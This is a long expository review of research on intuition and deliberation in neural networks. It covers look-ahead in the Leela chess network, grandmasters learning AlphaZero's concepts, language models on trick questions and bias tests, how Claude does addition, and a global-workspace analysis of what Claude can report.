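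Leela's design makes this easier to test than in most networks. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. For each position, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much information each square receives from every other. Of the 360 heads, 78 mostly connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network uses these heads partly to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

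From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered position into the run on the original. The most informative square was the destination of the follow-up move, h4 in the example. Copying its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the altered square and the destination of the immediate move, the most influential square had an average effect of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

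One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the immediate move. Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight between those two squares to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together. A probe could also predict the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, but the interventions are better evidence.

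Results are weaker for longer lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the seventh move, counting both players' moves (the player's own fourth). A probe predicted that move's square poorly, though better than a probe on an untrained network. Cruz also reports that the network processes more than one line of play. When an alteration disrupted the squares that mattered for one of two lines, the network often switched to the other.

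These results rule out a network that judges only by surface features of the current position, at least in puzzles like these, but they don't quite establish that it calculates. Masters recognise some combinations whole, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook, and a network that had learned such a combination as a single pattern would also need information about h4. The evidence for calculation over pattern recognition is mixed. Cruz found that the same head in layer 12 matters for the third, fifth and seventh moves, as one would expect if the network had a procedure it could reuse. But the head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and in puzzles where the three moves go to three different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Leela may have learned several procedures for common kinds of tactic, none of them as general as the search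 used to train it.

### Winning moves that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles for which a reading at some earlier layer gave the winning move and the final output did not. They call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them Black's queen stands on h3, deep in White's position. If it takes on f1 with check, Black mates on the next move, and everything else loses. The readings gave these probabilities to the winning capture and to a retreat to c8:

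| Reading | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| After layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| After layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The capture's early lead probably owes little to look-ahead. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and three of them throw the queen away. The rise to 88.3% after layer 12 is more interesting because that layer contains the head that Jenner and colleagues identified. When Sandmann and colleagues set the relevant weight in that head to zero, the capture's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the network was using information about future moves even though it ranked the retreat higher.

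When the network is run again on the position after the capture, its value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning, compared with 0.3% after the retreat. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move that the policy chose. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network computes the solution and does not use it. But making a move and running the network again is already one step of search. On the original position, in the same pass that produces the policy, the value output gives Black only a 1.4% chance of winning, and what the network has computed about the mate has only a small effect on the policy.

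Across all the forgotten puzzles, the tests for look-ahead gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The probe for the follow-up move reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues then looked at cases where the look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the one weight displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the other cases the move stayed first, so something else in the network must also have supported it.

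Their explanation for the reversal is that training gave the network a habit of playing safe. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the output prefers a quiet move. To measure the habit, they took a concept such as king safety and computed

Σ *π*(*m*) [*c*(*s*ₘ) − *c*(*s*)],

where *π*(*m*) is the probability that a reading gives to move *m*, and the bracket is the change in the concept's score when the player makes that move. In later layers, this average moved away from attacking the opponent's king and towards protecting one's own. They then added a direction to the activations at layer 13 that made the policy give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

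The intervention is weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears from these numbers. The winning move in a puzzle is usually forceful, so pushing the network towards aggression should raise its score whether or not it was suppressing a solution. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore.

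A further test shows that the training target did not cause the forgetting. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the winning move received 93.1% of the tries on average, so the policy would have learned to play it if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did. Keeping one's queen is usually good in ordinary games, and the network seems to have generalized this to rare positions where it is a mistake.

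### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero with search is known for the opposite style, and grandmasters have studied its games for their sacrifices and unusual plans. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from the network and teach them to people (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025).

They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned recently. For each position they took the line of play that the search chose and several lines that it rejected, and recorded the activations along each. They then looked for the list of weights *v* with the smallest total size ‖*v*‖₁ such that

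*v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ is the activation on the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ the activation on a rejected one. A list of zeros would satisfy this condition as it stands, so a workable version needs some minimum difference between the two sides. Keeping ‖*v*‖₁ small sets most of the weights to zero. The problem is convex, which means that a solution no small change can improve is the best one overall, so a computer can find it reliably. Each *v* is a candidate concept, a direction that separates what AlphaZero aims for from what it avoids.

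To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it, then checked whether this version chose the same moves as the final version on new positions of the same kind. They kept the concept only if the earlier version learned more from these examples than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they collected the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero activations. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Because the novelty test compares samples of games, a concept could pass it and still be familiar to a grandmaster.

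Four elite players took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally attempted new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
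|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, provoked a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had played the natural move, bishop directly to e3. The detour weakens Black's king, and in one line this allows a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and went from zero out of four on this concept to two out of four. On another concept, accepting a less safe king in return for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it on a puzzle afterwards.

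All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's analysis, although they included such a control when they taught the network. The players may also have learned something general about how AlphaZero plays, such as how little weight it gives to material, without learning the particular concepts. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn from a network's internal representations, but the sample is too small to show how much they learn or whether it helps them in their games.

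### What kind of resemblance this is

Chess provides the strongest evidence that a network's quick answers can be correct. Leela's policy learned from a game with stable patterns, and search corrected it on every position it played. The forgotten puzzles suggest that these conditions need to hold for the kind of position at hand, not just for chess as a whole. Feedback on millions of ordinary positions taught the network little about rare ones where the usual kind of move fails.

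The evidence partly supports the claim that networks organise things as people do. AlphaZero learned many human concepts without training on human games, but the fit was poorer in the deeper layers that Lomasov and colleagues examined, and Schut and colleagues selected concepts because human games expressed them less well. If the grandmasters did learn those concepts, people and networks can come to share ideas they did not share at first.

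Leela's process resembles human intuition only in broad terms. Its policy acquires skill much as Simon says people do, through practice that turns slow analysis into fast recognition. But a grandmaster looks ahead step by step and can usually report the moves, while Leela looks ahead within a single forward pass, and researchers had to intervene on the network's activations to discover this. An immediate, unexplained answer may therefore still depend on intermediate steps.

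The claim that networks give the same answers as people, mistakes included, is mostly untested for these chess networks. Leela's tendency to avoid sacrifices looks human, and many club players would also hesitate to give up a queen. To test whether the resemblance goes further, researchers would have to give the forgotten puzzles to players of similar strength and see whether they miss the same ones.

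## Trick questions that tempt people into fast wrong answers

Researchers have tested language models for human mistakes much more thoroughly than they have tested chess networks. They often use questions that psychologists designed to expose people's first, unconsidered answers. The best known is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

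For many people, 10 cents comes to mind at once. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Let *x* be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, so

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10,

which gives 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents.

The problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. Another type of CRT problem invites people to continue a pattern. If two machines make two widgets in two minutes, how long do five machines take to make five? The answer is two minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but five sounds right. Other CRT problems involve doubling. If a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave on day 60, the cave is half full on day 59, not day 30.

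Semantic illusions are questions that need no arithmetic but contain a false assumption, which people tend to miss even though they know better. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. In both kinds of test, researchers know the tempting answer in advance, so they can distinguish the typical human mistake from other mistakes.

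### Human-like errors came with size and then disappeared

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 CRT problems and 50 semantic illusions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They wrote new questions because the models had probably seen the published ones, with solutions, in training. For comparison, 455 people each answered four of the questions. The CRT results for people and the three most capable models were:

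| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that no person would, such as "a lot". Tempting wrong answers made up less than 5% of their responses, 21% of those from a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and 70 to 90% of those from the largest versions. A model apparently has to understand a question fairly well before it can make the mistake people make. Two of the smaller models got 15% of the problems right, but nearly all of these were machine problems, where repeating the most common number in the question happens to give the right answer.

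Semantic illusions showed the same rise and fall. One question was about the architect of the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong city. Hagendorff and colleagues counted "Antoni Gaudí" as the tempting answer only if the model also answered, when asked separately, that the church is in Barcelona. By this standard, GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 72% of the illusions, and people to 64%. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74% correctly and ChatGPT-4 88%.

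Human-like errors are less common in some other tests. According to *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. Even GPT-3.5, which made human-like errors most often, made them in only 21.7% of its responses.

### Whether the models gained reflection

Most of the ChatGPT models' improvement over GPT-3 on the CRT remained when they answered without writing out their reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5 normally wrote out some reasoning in 97% of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85%, which might suggest that they did better because they had gained reflection, while earlier models had only intuition. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues told both models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, and the written reasoning disappeared. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's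 fell from 95% to 88%, and its tempting wrong answers rose from 0 to 10%.

They also tried the opposite and told GPT-3 to use algebra. When it wrote out the steps, its tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%. Its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because its other wrong answers also rose, from 15% to 43%.

Practice had a larger effect. Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3 solved problems of the same type before each question. Its accuracy on the machine problems rose from 2% to 92% after two examples. On the doubling problems it rose from 12% to 92% after seven, and on the bat-and-ball type from 0 to 78% after 30. This resembles how people acquire intuition, by learning to recognise a type of problem, but the model may have learned very little about the problem itself. It could solve every doubling problem in the set by subtracting one from the total time. A model using that rule would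 say the cave was a quarter full on day 59, when the correct answer is day 58.

Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that the ChatGPT models' training data may also have included many similar problems. They think this is less likely to explain the models' performance on the semantic illusions, which are much more varied.

In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues gave the same 150 CRT problems to Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each listed option without writing any reasoning. Jev chose the correct answer 99% of the time. It also got 96% right on control versions in which the tempting answer is correct, so it had not just learned to reject tempting answers. This shows that a quick answer can avoid the trap. However, checking a listed answer of 5 cents is easier than finding it, and the problems had been public since 2023, so the result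 doesn't show that Jev would avoid the trap on an unfamiliar problem.

### When the usual answer no longer applies

Changing the names and numbers in a question doesn't make it much harder if the old method still works. A harder test keeps the familiar wording but changes what the question requires. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day he leaves to Monday, so the answer is simply that three days have passed. They gave 30 pairs of original and altered riddles to nine models, with extended reasoning turned off, and to 100 people.

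The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the answer assumed a trick that was no longer there. The size of the drop varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%.

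Memory explains part of this. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to write the rest word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to get the altered version wrong.

The percentages make the contrast with people look clearer than it is. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle ten times might also say that Friday is the horse. The Moses question tricks people in a similar way, by changing one detail of a story they know well. The models may be making the same kind of mistake as people, but with many more familiar texts.

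One could also defend the models because riddle-like wording nearly always signals a trick in the text they learned from, which makes it what Kahneman and Klein call a valid cue. It is therefore reasonable to expect a trick at first, but the rest of the question shows that there isn't one.

Longer reasoning does not reliably prevent these errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that even models trained to reason at length gave the original puzzle's solution to a simplified version about a fifth of the time. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Extra reasoning can even lead a model to reject the correct answer. In an example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a famous puzzle about multiplying rabbits is changed so that the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended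 reasoning answered that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual growing sequence. More recent models may do better.

### Preferences and beliefs

Trick questions test only one kind of human error. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a January 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Bini, Cong and colleagues tested twelve models from four companies on sixteen questions from the psychology of judgement. Six were about preferences and ten about beliefs.

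One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second, which is inconsistent if only the final amounts matter. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 repetitions, whereas Llama 3 70B always chose the certain option.

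Belief questions have an answer that follows from the facts or from probability theory. For example, a fair coin is no more likely to land tails after a run of heads. These are the numbers of questions on which each company's large model mostly gave the human-like answer (for preferences) or the rational one (for beliefs):

| Model | Human-like preferences, of 6 | Rational beliefs, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
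| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older models were less rational on belief questions and less human-like on preference questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on only two belief questions, and Claude 2 was mostly human-like on only one preference question. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power help it find the statistically correct belief. This would make sense, because raters reward agreement with people, while a probability question has a correct answer whatever people think. But they did not test this explanation. They also used a single question for most biases, so 100 identical answers show only how a model responds to one wording, and many of the questions are famous enough for a model to recall the textbook discussion.

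*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did better than people on a test of confirmation bias in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But on questions about word frequency, their answers showed signs of the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

### Bias in models trained to reason at length

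All of Bini and colleagues' models date from 2022 to 2024, and the prompt asked for the choice before the explanation. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested newer models that reason before they answer. If this reasoning corrects intuition, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan used 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases, in versions with and without a detail that should not affect the answer. The score for each was

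*s* = *k*(*t* − *c*)/(*n* − 1),

where *t* is the average answer with the detail, *c* the average without it, and *n* the number of points on the answer scale. The factor *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually go.

Reasoning models were not less biased than comparable models that answered directly. Their average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.031 larger on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned for longer. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Four other biases went the opposite way in all seven models, but the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

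This is fairly weak evidence against the value of deliberation, because GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of reasoning however much Kraishan allowed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. Some of the shifts may also not be errors. Kraishan points out that a model that maximised expected value would produce the reversed result for loss aversion, which the comparison counts as bias. The anchoring result is harder to defend as correct, because an irrelevant number should not move the answer in either direction. Kraishan also cites Knipper and colleagues (2025), who found that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases.

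### Whether a chain of thought is deliberation

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that a chain of thought serves as a System 2 process even though a quick, automatic process produces every token. Before producing each token, the model processes the question and everything it has written so far, so the text can work like a notepad. Their evidence is that GPT-3 did better when told to use algebra and that ChatGPT-4 did slightly worse when it could not write out its reasoning.

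An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why a notepad would help. They gave Jev simple games in which the best move depends on what a rational opponent will do. In one, the opponent does best with move Z whatever Jev plays. Against Z, Jev's payoff is 83 for option B and 62 for option C, but C has the higher average payoff over all the opponent's moves. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79. In games of this kind it chose correctly only 33% of the time, although it usually predicted the opponent's move correctly when asked for that alone. When the researchers added its prediction to the question and asked again, the same model chose correctly 94% of the time, so making two quick judgements in sequence worked much better than making one.

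The opposing view is that a chain of thought is just more output from the same process, with the same weaknesses. Its supporters can cite the rabbit puzzle, the persistence of anchoring, and *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reports that reasoning models failed at about the same point in a puzzle even when the prompt gave the full method for solving it. A system that deliberately followed rules should do better when given them. But one of the paper's puzzles takes 255 moves at the size where the models began to fail, and many people would also make a mistake in that many moves.

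Both sides are partly right. A chain of thought comes from the same process as a quick answer, but it can achieve more, as the game experiment shows and as Mercier and Sperber's account of reasoning would predict. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the later steps check the earlier ones. In models they often don't, but this doesn't distinguish models from people well, because people who get time to reconsider a reasoning problem also mostly keep their first answer.

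Models and people differ more clearly when their reasoning goes wrong. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models with 1,346 from people thinking aloud. The models used nearly every element of human reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and going back after a failed attempt, but they most often started on a solution before working out what the problem was. When people were wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent, and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed coherent even when it was wrong, which gave readers less warning of the error.

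## What a language model computes and what it can report

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. It doesn't show how the model computed each word, so even a coherent explanation can leave out the process that produced the answer. People's explanations of their own judgements have the same weakness. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly all said no.

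Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often know the result of a mental process without knowing the process. When asked for a reason, people name a cause that would seem plausible for anyone. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment tended to guess the same causes its participants had reported. Their conclusion doesn't cover all thinking, however. Herbert Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that people can report the steps of slow, deliberate problem solving fairly accurately while they work, which is why de Groot could learn something by asking chess players to think aloud.

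The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," and he used the term "tacit knowing" for knowledge that people rely on but cannot put into words. Chuma and colleagues retell his example of the police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness puts together a likeness. A witness who cannot describe the face can still match each drawn feature against her memory of it. Simon's cook admitted that she could not explain what she knew, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons for their choices even though they couldn't tell what had influenced them.

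### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When they asked it for 36 + 59, it answered 95 without writing any steps. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. Their analysis of the calculation found two parallel paths and no carrying.

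When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Some features respond to a number near 36 and others to a number near 60, and together they activate features for a sum of around 92. The other path determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which works like an entry in a memorised table and indicates a sum ending in 5. Later features combine the two results. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so the estimate can be a few units off and the answer will still be right. The first path also doesn't need to carry a 1, because it works with the overall size of each number.

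Lindsey and colleagues found the paths with an attribution graph, using the method that *Circuit Tracing* introduced. To learn what each feature responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid. A feature for the approximate size of a sum appears as a diagonal band, while a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" appears as separate points ten units apart. They then suppressed or replaced groups of features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted. The table-like features were also active in text without a written sum, such as reference lists where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

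The model's explanation is wrong as a report of what it computed, but it can still be a reasonable answer. "How did you get that?" can be a request to justify the result, and carrying does justify it. A teacher who knew the answer by heart might give the same explanation. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but learned to add because correct answers lowered the loss. This training did not push the model to make its explanations match its calculations.

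### Heuristics or rotating dials

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described arithmetic in language models in terms that sound quite different. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics". They found individual units that respond to simple patterns, such as an answer between 150 and 180, and raise the probability of every answer that fits. No single unit determines the answer, but the right number fits more of the active patterns than any other, so it gets the highest probability.

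Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found periodic representations in three mid-sized models. A number *a* appears in the activations roughly as the list

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*),

with a cosine and a sine for each of several periods *T*, including 10 and 100. As *a* increases, the cosine and sine go round a circle while the first entry keeps growing, so the numbers lie along a helix. Each circle works like a dial, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A network can do this by multiplying and subtracting, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

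On the dial with period 10, each unit is 36°. The number 36 points to 216° and 59 to 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the dial with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the two angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95. Reading this second dial slightly wrong would still give a number in the nineties, and the period-10 dial would supply the last digit.

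The idea has a precedent in *modular* addition, where numbers wrap around, so 5 + 7 equals 2 if the cycle has length 10. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) reviews work by Nanda and colleagues, who found a network that solved such problems by rotation around a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models that had learned ordinary addition from text. In one of them, GPT-J, they found that some components build the helix for *a* + *b* from the helices for *a* and *b*, and others use it to produce the answer.

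These accounts overlap. A unit that responds to every sum ending in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin's sense. It is also periodic, because its response repeats every ten numbers. Claude's last-digit path fits either description. The accounts disagree about whether such units are parts of one general method or separate rules that happen to work together. A general method should succeed about equally well on all numbers the model represents accurately, whereas a collection of rules should fail where few rules apply. The studies also examined different models, which may have learned different solutions, but none of the studies found the school method.

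### A workspace of words the model could say

The addition example shows that a model can fail to report a calculation. A much larger study examines which internal representations a model can report, using a framework from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared, limited-capacity workspace that many processors can read. Other processing happens without awareness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives planning a shopping trip as an example of processing that uses the workspace, and adjusting one's posture as an example of processing that doesn't.

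Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with the same functions in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. They began with a practical definition: a representation is reportable if strengthening it would, on average, make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. To find such representations, they measured how a small change in the activation *h* at one layer would alter the activation at the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. The average of these effects over 1,000 prompts is a table of numbers *J*, called the Jacobian. The model already has a table *U* that converts its last activation into a score for every token. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores

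*UJh*

therefore rank the words that *h* inclines the model to say. The logit lens that researchers applied to Leela leaves out *J*, as though every layer used the same coordinates. Averaging over many prompts matters because a representation can promote a word in one particular context without being generally available for report.

Each row of *UJ* is a direction for one token. The "J-space" is the set of activations that can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The scores are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, the highest-scoring tokens often name concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the scores mostly predict the next token.

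Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these concepts by swapping one for another and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They asked it to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" ranked high just before the answer, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also gave it the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active although the word appeared nowhere, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

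That the J-space affects what the model says is hardly surprising, since its definition depends on effects on words. It is more informative that the same representations carry unspoken steps of reasoning. To check whether other representations of a concept would do as well, Gurnee and colleagues computed each concept's direction without using *J*, split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and made the swap with each part separately:

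| Task | Variation inside the J-space | Success, J-space part | Success, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The naming task counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and the two-step task if the new answer ranked first. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space part at its original value, which prevented later layers from rebuilding the concept there. The small reportable part of a representation therefore accounts for most of its effect on the model's answers in these tasks.

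The model can also hold something in the J-space while writing about something else. Researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and they found "nine" in the J-space, followed by "seven" in deeper layers. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept less active than telling it to think about the concept, but more active than saying nothing about it. People told not to think of a white bear show a similar effect.

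### What goes on outside the workspace

If the J-space works like a workspace, routine processing should continue without it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it said "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text, and when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, guided by information that the swap hadn't changed.

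In another experiment, the model continued a text with regular line breaks, which it does by keeping track of how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the J-space during this task, and swapping numbers there did not change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. Evidently, the same information can be available for report in one task but not in another.

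In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to almost zero under the heaviest version. Performance hardly fell on classifying sentiment, judging grammar and finding answers in a given passage. On school mathematics problems, it fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the model could keep intermediate results in the text.

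The division only partly matches the human one. The model could also still answer multiple-choice exam questions without the J-space, although people usually have to think about them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a model as whatever doesn't need the J-space. Automatic processing would then bypass the workspace by definition, so the comparison with people has to use tasks that researchers classify beforehand.

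### What the critics accept

Anthropic studied its own models, then invited outside specialists to respond and published their replies. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, are enthusiastic, but *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which they wrote with colleagues, lists several differences between language models and the brain. The brain keeps information in the workspace through loops of activity, which depend on backward connections that language models lack. About 25 J-space directions are active at once, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory. However, many of the 25 are near-synonyms, and later analyses suggest about six distinct ideas.

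Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded by feeding the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was close to the activation for one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but a sharp choice between two readings doesn't establish that concepts compete for a place in a limited workspace.

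In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters. In the theory, a full workspace also connects specialised modules, but the study did not identify such modules. They add that the method selects directions with large effects on the output, which makes it less surprising that many later components respond to them. This objection does not undermine the swapping experiments, but it weakens the case for calling the J-space one mechanism.

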